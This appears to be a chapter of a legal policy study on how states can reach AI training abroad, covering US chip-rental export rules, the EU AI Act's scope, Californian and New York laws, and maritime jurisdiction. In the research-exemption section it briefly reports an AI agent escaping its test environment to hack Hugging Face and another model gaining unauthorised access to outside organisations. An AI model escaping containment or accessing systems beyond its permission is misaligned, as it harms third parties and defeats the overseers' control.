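American export law still applies to a chip after it changes owners, but until November 2026 it did not cover most people who only used the chip over a network. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy a top Nvidia processor could still rent time on one, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. Chinese developers did this on a large scale in Southeast Asia. The United States is now trying to stop them by regulating the supply of chips to the data centers they rent from.

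### Why renting was not an export

In October 2008 a company asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. A provider would be exporting only if it also sent controlled software, or gave the customer unpublished manuals or advice on using the system.

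According to the letter, when a foreign customer downloads the results of the computation, the provider is not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. The customer is not the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. On this reasoning, if a foreign company trained a model on rented American servers and downloaded it abroad, there would ordinarily be no exporter to regulate.

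Since the service was outside the EAR, providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The rules on US persons still applied if a provider knew that its service would directly assist certain weapons projects. Knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" of this, but a provider that can't see what its customers are running will rarely have that awareness.

BIS had restricted remote use before. One licence exception let companies export computers on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them "either physically or computationally". The 2009 letter said this condition did not apply to cloud services in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. But the condition shows that BIS could regulate remote use by attaching terms to hardware exports, as it did again in 2026.

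The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it. It found no export of software, even if the customer was a foreign government. DeButts (2014) counted this as the bureau's third opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the guidance on how providers could lawfully serve foreign users.

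Each letter answered one company based on the facts that company had given, so BIS could have taken a different view later. When BIS tightened the chip controls in October 2023, it asked for comments on whether to regulate cloud access too, but it did not change its position for another three years.

### Chinese companies in Malaysia and Indonesia

In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, according to the Wall Street Journal. Their employer, which the newspaper did not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips. The company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. As scrutiny in Singapore increased, the data center asked it to sign through a local company, so it registered one in Malaysia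 with three Malaysian directors.

The Journal described a second case that November. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had spent about $100 million on 2,304 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in 32 racks of 72, for a data center in Jakarta. The customer for the chips was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had much larger plans. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance intended to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia that would belong to a cloud company called Aolani. The Financial Times had already reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centers. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China.

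These arrangements appear to have been lawful under US export rules at the time, provided that the foreign owner kept the chips and the customer did not use them for weapons or military intelligence. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), those rules did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in places where sending the chips would have required a licence. Selling the same servers to INF Tech, or to an INF Tech subsidiary in Jakarta, would have required a licence.

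The legal result therefore depended on who possessed the hardware, but possession matters little to someone training a model. A company that rents a whole cluster for several years gets nearly everything an owner would, apart from the resale value. Host countries' rules did not fill the gap. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required notice before anyone exports or tranships American AI chips, but this does not cover rentals, because the chips stay where they are.

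The suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026, are different because they concern the possible diversion of chips, which was illegal without a licence long before the new rule.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, has been in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, if they are going to a data center that supplies a lot of computing power to companies from certain countries. It does not redefine renting as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension" of the existing licence requirement for sending such chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world.

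The licence requirement applies when the person supplying the chips has "knowledge" of how the data center will use them, which, as in the 2009 letter, includes awareness that a use is highly probable. BIS also expects chip exporters, foreign foundries and data centers to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, so a seller can't safely avoid knowledge by not asking.

The rule applies to customers that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is by far the most important of these. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, so it still applies when a customer rents through a reseller, and it also applies to a Chinese company's local subsidiary. The company in the Malaysian suitcase case would count as Chinese despite its Malaysian directors, as long as someone could trace its ultimate parent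 to China.

The control applies only if the computing power exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of chip performance used in the export rules. Morrison Foerster explain that this total can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100 chips in Singapore and 500 in Johor. Each site provides about 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, they provide 15.8 million together and the control applies.

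A data center might not start serving such customers until after its chips arrive. Because a change of use counts as a transfer, whoever makes the change then needs a licence, whether that is the owner, the operator or someone else, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

Data centers already supplying this much power to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case, with no general presumption of refusal.

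The control does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This exception could be valuable to ByteDance, whose main business depends on recommender systems. It may also be hard to police, since a company can train a recommender and then a language model on the same chips.

Under an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, BIS now writes "super intelligence" (SI) wherever it used to write "artificial intelligence". The rule therefore calls an H100 from 2022 an "advanced SI" item, but the new name does not change which chips the rule covers.

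### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 757.6 chips.

A data center can provide 757 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold, but not 758. At the rate of useful work assumed for Firm F's run, 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 758 chips could perform

758 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.36 × 10^24 FLOP

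in ninety days. This is about 2.4 percent of the 10^26 FLOP limit in the example. A company with 757 chips would need ten and a half years to reach that limit.

A smaller run can still produce a strong model. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.79 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. The same number of chip-hours would take about five months on 757 chips. Developers have since moved to much larger runs, so the threshold would keep a Chinese company from competing at the frontier with chips rented at one site. The company could still train a model that would have been near the frontier two years ago.

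The reported rentals were all well above the threshold. The calculation below assumes the chips in the first Malaysian case were H100s and uses a TPP of about 36,000 for a Blackwell chip.

| Cluster | Chips | TPP (millions) | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's cluster in China | 2,048 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Unnamed company in Malaysia | about 2,400 | 38 | 3.2 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 2,304 | 83 | 6.9 |
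| ByteDance's plan for Malaysia | about 36,000 | 1,296 | 108 |

DeepSeek's cluster is only there for scale, because the rental control does not apply to chips a company has at home.

It is less clear whether to add together the computing power of several customers. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to computing power for "companies" from the listed countries and in another to power for "an entity". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site, their combined 15.8 million TPP exceeds the threshold, although none comes close to it alone. The word "aggregate" suggests that their computing power should be added together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how computing power is added up among the main issues for companies to raise in public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

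The threshold also restricts training more than running a finished model. A developer that split a large training run between sites would almost certainly make them linked data centers, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Copies of a finished model can answer users independently, so a company may be able to spread them across separate sites that each stay below the threshold.

### Whether earlier rentals were legal

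When BIS issued the rule, it also made assertions about the legal status of past deployments in data centers that already served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". Large penalties may depend on them, since a seller could face a civil penalty of up to $200 million on a $100 million sale of servers.

The best argument against the operators applies when a data center bought chips to fill one Chinese company's order. BIS could say that this company was the real end user from the beginning, so the chip seller needed a licence under the headquarters test. The 2009 letter dealt with a different kind of service, in which many customers shared machines and the provider often could not tell who was using which.

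But the letter's reasoning applied to any number of customers, because it depended on whether the provider sent the customer anything. BIS also knew for years that companies were relying on it. Supporters of the new rule described the earlier practice as a gap in the law. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The 90-day period would also be odd if these services were already illegal.

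Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule considerably narrows the position in the 2009 and 2014 opinions but does not completely reverse it. That seems right, because renting computing power to a Chinese company is still not an export in itself, and a small rental remains outside the control.

### Costs to host countries and problems of enforcement

The burden falls largely on companies in Southeast Asia. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that limits on remote use could increase compliance requirements for the region's cloud providers and data center operators. They now have to trace their customers' owners and work out whether several sites count as one. An operator that bought thousands of chips for a Chinese customer must get a licence or find another customer for them.

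The day after BIS released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An operator in Singapore or Malaysia could therefore face pressure from both governments over the same contract.

The rule's unusual origin may make its interpretation harder to predict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS still has to answer exporters'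 questions about the rule's wording.

As with the other chip controls, enforcement depends mainly on the operator needing more American chips. An operator that already has all the chips it wants, and has no American customers or assets, has less to lose by breaking the rules.

BIS also has to find out who the customers are. A chip shipment leaves customs records and serial numbers, but the evidence of a rental is mostly in the operator's contracts and account logs. An operator with a large Chinese customer has little reason to share those records voluntarily.

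### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would take a more direct approach by amending the export control statute so that BIS could regulate remote access to a controlled item as well as its physical supply. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November.

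BIS did not need the bill to control the supply of chips, but the bill would still make a difference. Under the present rule, an operator that bought its chips years ago and has not changed how it uses them may argue that nothing has happened that counts as an export or a transfer. A statute covering remote access would apply to the rental itself, regardless of when the chips arrived. It would also weaken any argument in court that BIS had stretched a law about shipping goods to cover a service.

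A rental contract between an Indonesian company and a Chinese one, for machines in Jakarta, has no connection with the United States except the origin of the chips. Other governments already dispute whether that connection gives the United States authority to regulate a sale, and they would have at least as much reason to dispute the bill's rule on rentals.

### The data center operator

A state can also regulate the company that runs the machines. Such regulation has a firmer basis in international law if the operator is headquartered in that state. It can also work when the chips are old or contain no American technology, because the operator controls access to them. An export ban doesn't stop someone from using a chip they already have, but an operator can end a customer's access within minutes.

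Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how many data centers a state could regulate in this way. They collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States and recorded each operator's national affiliation. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, or about 140, but these accounted for 48 percent of the total investment. If both percentages cover the same projects, the average American-operated project involved about four times as much investment as the average of the others.

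The researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity because operators rarely publish how many chips they have. This is reasonable for a first estimate, although the money also pays for land, buildings and power, and companies do not always build what they announce. The researchers could not identify an operator for a large share of the projects. Some of these may be American-run, so the 18 percent figure could be too low.

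The result suggests that the United States could cover about half of the computing power planned in other countries by regulating American operators, without tracing individual chips. But in the cases above, the operators renting to Chinese companies were Indosat, which is Indonesian, and Aolani, which is Southeast Asian. Limits on American operators alone would have missed both, and stricter limits might send more customers to companies like them.

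### Identifying customers and reporting large runs

A computing provider can refuse a prohibited customer only if it knows who the customer is. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed borrowing the checks banks use against money laundering. Providers would verify the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government.

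In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers, make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on.

Until officials set a better test, that order covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but only if they were trained on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that capacity takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Firm F's 32,500 chips have a capacity of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, so its provider would not have had to report the training run, even though the run exceeds 10^26 operations. A reporting rule meant to catch developers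 who train for longer on smaller clusters should count total operations rather than cluster speed.

Operators can estimate that total without looking at a customer's code or data, because their billing records show how many chips the customer rented and for how long. An H100 at full speed, again with 16-bit numbers, would need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. A customer who rented less than that can't have reached the limit in this format. Firm F rents 70.2 million chip-hours, so it could have exceeded the limit, but its bill does not prove that it did. With 8-bit numbers, which let the chip work about twice as fast, the minimum falls to 14 million.

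In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also use technical data, such as network traffic between chips, to distinguish training from other work. This would reduce false alarms, but it would also make customers worry about confidentiality, since their provider may be developing competing models.

Resellers are a more basic difficulty. Reuters reported in 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid an intermediary about $28,000 for access to Amazon servers with Nvidia chips that the university could not have imported. Amazon's direct customer in such a case is the intermediary, so identity checks have to continue down the chain to the actual user, and each additional company makes them more expensive and less reliable. Large training runs are easier to trace than small rentals like this one, because few customers need tens of thousands of connected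 chips at once and the contracts are worth tens of millions of dollars.

State D can order the data center operator in State C to identify Firm F, report the run and cut off access, although C may object. The American rental rule would apply only if F's headquarters were in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, in which case its 32,500 chips would be about 43 times the threshold. If F is based anywhere else, the rule does not cover it, however large its run and even though it has no licence from State A.

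## Law that follows the product: rules based on market and effects

A state that has no jurisdiction over a developer, its engineers, its chips or its data center can still decide what people may sell and use on its own territory. Governments regulate imported cars and medicines this way, and the European Union mainly does the same with AI models. Such a rule rests on the territorial principle, so other states have less reason to object to it than to an order aimed at a foreign factory, even though the rule can also change what the factory does.

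### What Article 2 of the AI Act covers

Article 2 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers who place a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, like those behind chatbots) on the EU market, regardless of where they are established or where they trained the model. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope*, an unofficial copy that includes the definitions, shows that a provider may do this "for payment or free of charge", so a developer that gives its model away in the EU is also a provider.

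The Act goes further for AI systems, which are finished applications built on one or more models. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) if the system's output "is used in the Union". Suppose a bank in Frankfurt sends loan applications to a contractor in India, which scores them with its AI system and returns the scores. The Act applies to the contractor even though nobody has sold the system in Europe.

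According to Recital 22, the output clause is meant to prevent circumvention. Recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, are not binding by themselves. This one refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, which is narrower than the wording of the article and would exclude a company whose output reached the EU by accident. The clause mentions only systems, so a foreign developer that never offers its general-purpose model in the EU does not come under the rules for models just because text the model generated ends up there.

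Yew and colleagues describe ways around the output clause. A company could have an employee outside the EU read the system's recommendation and send the European client his own decision, then argue that the client received human judgement and not AI output. It could also pass the output through an ordinary rule-based program before sending it to the client. A regulator could reasonably reject the human-judgement argument if the employee approved nearly every recommendation, but it would need records from abroad to show this.

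Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years, answers questions from the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules), and must resign if it thinks the provider is breaking them. This gives the Commission a contact on EU territory, where it can lawfully enforce its decisions, although the provider's computers and most of its staff may remain out of reach. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

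### Research and work before release

The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues point out that this exemption does not clearly exclude commercial research. A second exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release.

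Two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed why these exemptions matter. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) calls this a structural gap, because the Act's duties depend on a market release that had not happened.

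Others read the Act more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside its scope. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a company that builds its own model into a product it sells in the EU has placed the model on the market, even if customers cannot buy the model separately. The recital exempts a model used purely for internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that, even during development, a provider must inform the Commission once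 it is aware that a model belongs to the most advanced class.

The broad reading is quite persuasive for a company like OpenAI, which sells in Europe and usually tests a model because it plans to sell it, but much weaker for a developer with no European business. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market, so even the early duty to notify applies only to a company that has sold there or plans to.

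### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, wherever it earned the money.

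So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August and finds that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative and prepared their documents. Huxiu reports more than 30 recipients. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

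*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still collecting information, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. It also describes an open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to be ready to go as far as fines and removal from the market. They warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing they used.

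The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the market test and the two research exemptions unchanged. It postponed most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. The ban applies to selling, supplying and using such systems, but according to Recital 12 it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images of this kind.

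The same regulation lets AI Office inspectors enter business premises, but only those "located in the Union". This power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For anything abroad, the AI Office has to order the company to supply records or give remote access, and it can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover until the company complies.

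### What triggers the Californian and New York laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act start from the training of a model and not from its sale.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Required link to the territory |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a general-purpose model on the market, with extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | The EU market |
| SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or starting to | None stated |
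| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York |

SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Whether or not they sell a model, these developers must publish safety plans that explain how they protect unreleased models from theft, and must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Huxiu notes that the law counts the computing used to retrain a model, but that its core disclosure duties apply only when a model is deployed. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, small compared with the roughly $140 million cost of a run like Firm F's.

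SB 53 has no territorial clause, but a California court would probably not apply it to every large developer in the world, because courts there presume that state laws do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature has made that clear. This presumption has hardly mattered so far, since several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California. It would matter for a developer that trained abroad, had no office in the state and did not sell there. The New York wording is more explicit, and applies when a company trains a model in Texas and then offers it to New Yorkers, but not when a company trains and uses a model entirely abroad.

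### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*: a rule that stopped at the border

A rule that covers an act may not apply when the act takes place abroad, as a British copyright case shows. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, arguing that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. The United Kingdom's copyright statute forbids copying in the United Kingdom. Getty had no evidence that any of the training had taken place there, and it dropped the training claim during the trial in June 2025. Stability's London headquarters made no difference, because whether the statute applies depends on where the copying happens, not on who is responsible for it.

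Getty also dropped a claim about the images that users generated, after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts. Getty's main remaining copyright claim relied on a provision that bars people from importing an "infringing copy" into the United Kingdom or dealing in one. The term includes an article made abroad if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. The provision was meant for goods such as pirated books, but Getty argued that it also covered a model that people in Britain could download.

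On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the import claim. She accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded model could in principle count. But she found that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because it does not store or reproduce the photographs it was trained on. Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim, concerning images with imitations of its watermarks that some early versions of the model had produced. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the import claim.

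A week after the London judgment, a Munich court took a different view in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model. If a British court accepted that reasoning, the ban on imports could cover some foreign-trained models. The difference is partly factual, since a model that can repeat a song word for word is more obviously a copy than one that has learned what photographs look like.

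A limit on the size of training runs would be harder to check from the product. Memorised lyrics can show up in a model's output, but the amount of computing used to train a model can't be reliably determined from the finished model. A market rule based on training size therefore has to require developers to prove how they trained a model, and bar the model if they can't.

### Selling conditions that cover training abroad

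The EU wrote its AI Act to avoid the result in the Getty case. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' right to opt out of some uses of their work. Under recital 106, this duty applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, regardless of where the training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain an advantage in Europe by applying lower copyright standards elsewhere.

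Lawyers have two main doubts about recital 106. First, a recital can help to interpret a binding article but cannot add a duty that the article lacks, and Article 53 does not mention training abroad. Second, Article 53 requires providers to have a policy of complying with EU copyright law, but it is unsettled whether that law covers training abroad. If it does not, a provider could meet the requirement and still train abroad on works whose owners had opted out.

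The best reply is that the EU is setting a condition for selling in its market, not applying its copyright law to a foreign data center. California similarly banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. In 2023 the US Supreme Court refused to strike down the ban. The ruling concerned the US Constitution, not international law, but it shows that a market rule can regulate how a product is made elsewhere if the legislature writes it plainly, and Article 53 is less plain than California's ban.

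The Commission seems ready to test the point. Its first requests to developers also covered copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Even if its interpretation prevails, the remedy will be a fine or an order from the Commission. A photographer whose pictures a company used abroad would still need her own copyright claim to get compensation.

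Foreign governments may also resist such rules. From 2012 the EU charged airlines for the carbon emissions of whole flights that landed at or left from its airports, including the parts over other countries and the high seas. The EU's Court of Justice had upheld the scheme, reasoning that it applied only to airlines that chose to fly there, but China, the United States and others objected so strongly that the EU soon exempted flights to and from other continents.

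### The effects doctrine in practice

The effects doctrine might cover a model that nobody has sold, because it requires only an effect within the country, whereas a market rule requires a sale or use there. American courts adopted the doctrine in 1945, in a case about foreign aluminium producers who had agreed in Switzerland to limit their output. The court held that American competition law applied because the producers had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so.

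Later decisions and statutes narrowed the doctrine without abandoning it. Since 1982 American competition law has generally required foreign conduct to have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect in the United States. In 1993 the Supreme Court let American plaintiffs sue London reinsurers for conduct that British law allowed but did not require, which meant the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. In 2004 the Court ruled against foreign buyers who had paid inflated prices to a vitamin cartel, on the assumption that their losses were independent of any harm in the United States. The EU's Court of Justice at first asked where companies had put an agreement into practice, but in 2017 it accepted a test of foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects.

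A company that trains abroad and sells to users at home would often meet these tests, though a state that can regulate the sale hardly needs the doctrine. The doctrine is much harder to apply to training alone, because a court would struggle to call the risk from a training run a direct or immediate effect before any harm had occurred. If a mere possibility of harm were enough, every state could claim authority over every large training run, which is the kind of unlimited jurisdiction that critics of the doctrine fear.

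The Hugging Face hack is a clearer case because the agent did real damage outside the company developing it while still in testing. A state where such damage occurs can claim jurisdiction with some confidence. The main drawback is that the state can act only after the damage is done. This is acceptable in competition law because a cartel member can pay back the overcharge, but a government that limits training because it fears an irreversible disaster cannot rely on a fine afterwards.

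### Models that never reach the market

Besides selling a powerful model, a developer can use it to write code, do research or train its next model. The developer's choice of use affects how far the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply.

| What happens to a model trained outside the EU | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells access to users in the EU | Yes |
| The developer builds it into a product it sells in the EU | Yes, on the reading in recital 97 |
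| The developer releases it free in the EU | Yes, with lighter duties for some open-source models |
| The developer uses it only for its own research abroad | No |
| Thieves copy it and post it online | Unclear, because the developer has not released it |

Market rules can legally cover models released for free, but they are hard to enforce. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Enforcement is even harder when a model is stolen, because the thief will not comply with the AI Office. A law can require developers to protect their models, as SB 53 does in part. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) mentions similar provisions in New York's bill. Such duties need to apply during development, when a market rule may not yet cover the developer.

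The most serious gap in market-based rules is internal use, because some of the feared events would occur before a model reaches the market. A government might want to forbid training runs above a certain size, or the development of models that can improve themselves without human help. A developer would do either of these in its own data center, possibly months before it has anything to sell. Even if a market rule then keeps the model off the market, the developer still has it.

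### Whether developers need the market

Defenders of market rules reply that the companies able to train the largest models need customers everywhere, so they will follow a large market's rules from the start. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread without a treaty when the market is too valuable to leave and one worldwide version of a product is cheaper than several. Rules on training should spread more easily than rules on features, because a developer can switch off a feature for European users but would have to train a second model to change the training data only for them.

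There is some evidence of this in AI. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. All but Mistral are American. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. In 2023, OpenAI also threatened to leave the EU but dropped the threat within days.

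But signing the code does not show that a company changed its behaviour outside Europe. Several signatories had published safety policies before the code existed, and its drafters drew on that practice, so the companies helped shape the code. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back* reports that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty. Meta had earlier kept a model out of the EU altogether. In November 2026, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels was still warning that fierce competition was leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. That suggests the Act had not yet changed the behaviour that most worried the Commission.

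Whether a developer complies also depends on how much a rule demands. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU will probably accept a rule that raises its training costs by 17 percent, the highest estimate for the AI Act, to keep that revenue. If the EU instead refused to admit any model above a certain size, the developer would have to compare its European revenue with what a larger model could earn elsewhere. It might well give up Europe, or sell an older and smaller model there. The threat of exclusion becomes much stronger if the United States, Japan and other large markets adopt the same rule, because the developer then has few customers left for a larger model.

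Some developers do not need access to the markets these rules cover. A government laboratory is publicly funded and does not need customers, and the AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A Chinese company may earn enough from domestic sales. An investment firm could train a model for its own trading and never release it. Market rules therefore work best on large commercial developers, which now train many of the largest models, and worst on a state developing AI for its own use.

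State A could ban the sale or use on its territory of any model trained without a licence using more than 10^26 FLOP. Firm F would then lose the users in State A for whom it trained the model, even if States B, C and D allowed the training. The rule would not stop the training run, and it would not apply if F kept the model for its own use in State C or sold it only outside State A.

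## Ships, satellites and data embassies

A developer that sells nothing in a regulated market might also try to do without a host country by putting its chips on a ship, on a platform at sea or in orbit. At least one state nearly always has jurisdiction in these places, usually because the ship or satellite is on its register. A data embassy, by contrast, stands on the host country's land, but the host lets another state's law apply inside.

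### Flag states and coastal states

At sea, the answer depends on how far out the computers are and whether they are on a ship or a fixed structure.

| Where the computers are | State with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Within 12 nautical miles of a coast | The coastal state |
| On a fixed platform 12 to 200 nautical miles out | The coastal state |
| On a ship more than 12 nautical miles out | The flag state, which registered the ship |
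| On a ship with no nationality | No single state, and any state's warships may board |
| On a ship in port | The port state, alongside the flag state |

A barge moored 50 miles offshore for a year is harder to classify. Its owner would call it a ship, but the coastal state would probably call it a platform.

On the high seas, a ship is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, with a few exceptions. Article 94 of the *UN Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1982) requires the flag state to keep a register of its ships and apply its law to each ship and its master, officers and crew. The convention also calls for a "genuine link" between ship and state, but in 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a weak link doesn't entitle other states to reject a ship's nationality. Shipowners can therefore register in Panama or Liberia without doing business there, and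 an AI developer could likewise choose a flag state outside an AI agreement.

The *Norstar* case shows how strong the flag state's position is. The *Norstar*, a Panamanian tanker, refuelled yachts off the Italian coast, beyond territorial waters. Spain seized it in port in 1998 at Italy's request. In 2019 the same tribunal held that Italy had breached the freedom of navigation by applying its criminal and customs law to what the ship did on the high seas. It is less clear how far the ruling limits a state's authority over its own nationals aboard a foreign ship.

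A ship that gives up its flag has less legal protection than one registered in a state with lax rules. Warships may board a ship without nationality, and a ship that switches between two flags for convenience can lose the protection of both. States disagree about what the law allows after boarding. American courts allow any state to apply its law to a stateless ship, while some lawyers would require a further connection, such as the nationality of the crew.

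The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already has an exception for pirate radio stations, which used to broadcast from ships to listeners on land. Article 109 lets several states prosecute the broadcasters, including their home state and any state where people can receive the signal. An AI agreement could include a similar article on unlicensed training runs, but it would not allow the parties to board ships registered in states that had not joined.

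A training ship would also need roughly 10,000 tonnes of marine fuel over ninety days to generate the 23 megawatts that Firm F's chips draw, not counting power for cooling. After *Norstar*, a state would struggle to punish a foreign tanker for delivering the fuel on the high seas, but it could stop the fuel from leaving its own ports.

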